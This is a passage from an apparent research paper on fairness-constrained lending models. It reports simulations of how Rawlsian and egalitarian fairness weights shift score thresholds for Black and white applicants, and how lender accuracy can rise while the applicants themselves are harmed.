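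The simulation used 500,000 applicants based on the 2003 credit scores, 88% of them white and 12% Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Under Rawlsian fairness, the threshold for white applicants stayed close to 600, and the lender's later losses fell as the fairness weight rose from 0 to about 0.2. Under egalitarian fairness, the white threshold rose to 700 at a weight of about 0.4, and because most applicants were white, the lender's later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

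The benefit of Rawlsian fairness grew with the number of points people gained by repaying. The threshold for Black applicants was about 655 when fairness had no weight.

| Points gained by repaying | Dominated fairness weights | Threshold for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | about 550 |

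These results may understate what fairness costs the lender, because they count its losses only after scores have changed and leave out what it lost on the extra loans in the first round. The simulations also assumed that a rejection lowers a score by 50 points. With a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting, a loan is better for a person's score, on average, than a rejection if their chance of repaying is above 44%. If rejection had no effect, as Liu and colleagues assumed, the threshold would be 67%.

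A fall in the lender's losses is not evidence that applicants have benefited, especially if the lender measures losses by counting mistakes. Rejecting people with a 50% chance of repaying is a mistake half the time. If the lender accepts them, and those who default then have only a 20% chance of repaying a future loan, rejecting the defaulters next time is a mistake only 20% of the time. The lender's decisions become more accurate because these people are less able to repay.

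Valdrighi and colleagues showed this with an extreme case in which defaults lowered scores and nothing raised them. As the fairness weight increased, Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell while the lender's measured accuracy improved. When they measured the lender's results by profit instead of accuracy, ignoring fairness did at least as well as giving it any weight.

The fairness measure can also improve when people are harmed, if it counts only rejections of qualified people. When rejection damages someone's finances so badly that they can no longer repay a loan, they stop counting as qualified, and their group's measured burden falls. A lender should therefore track each group's average chance of repaying, including the people it rejected, alongside its own losses and the two gaps.
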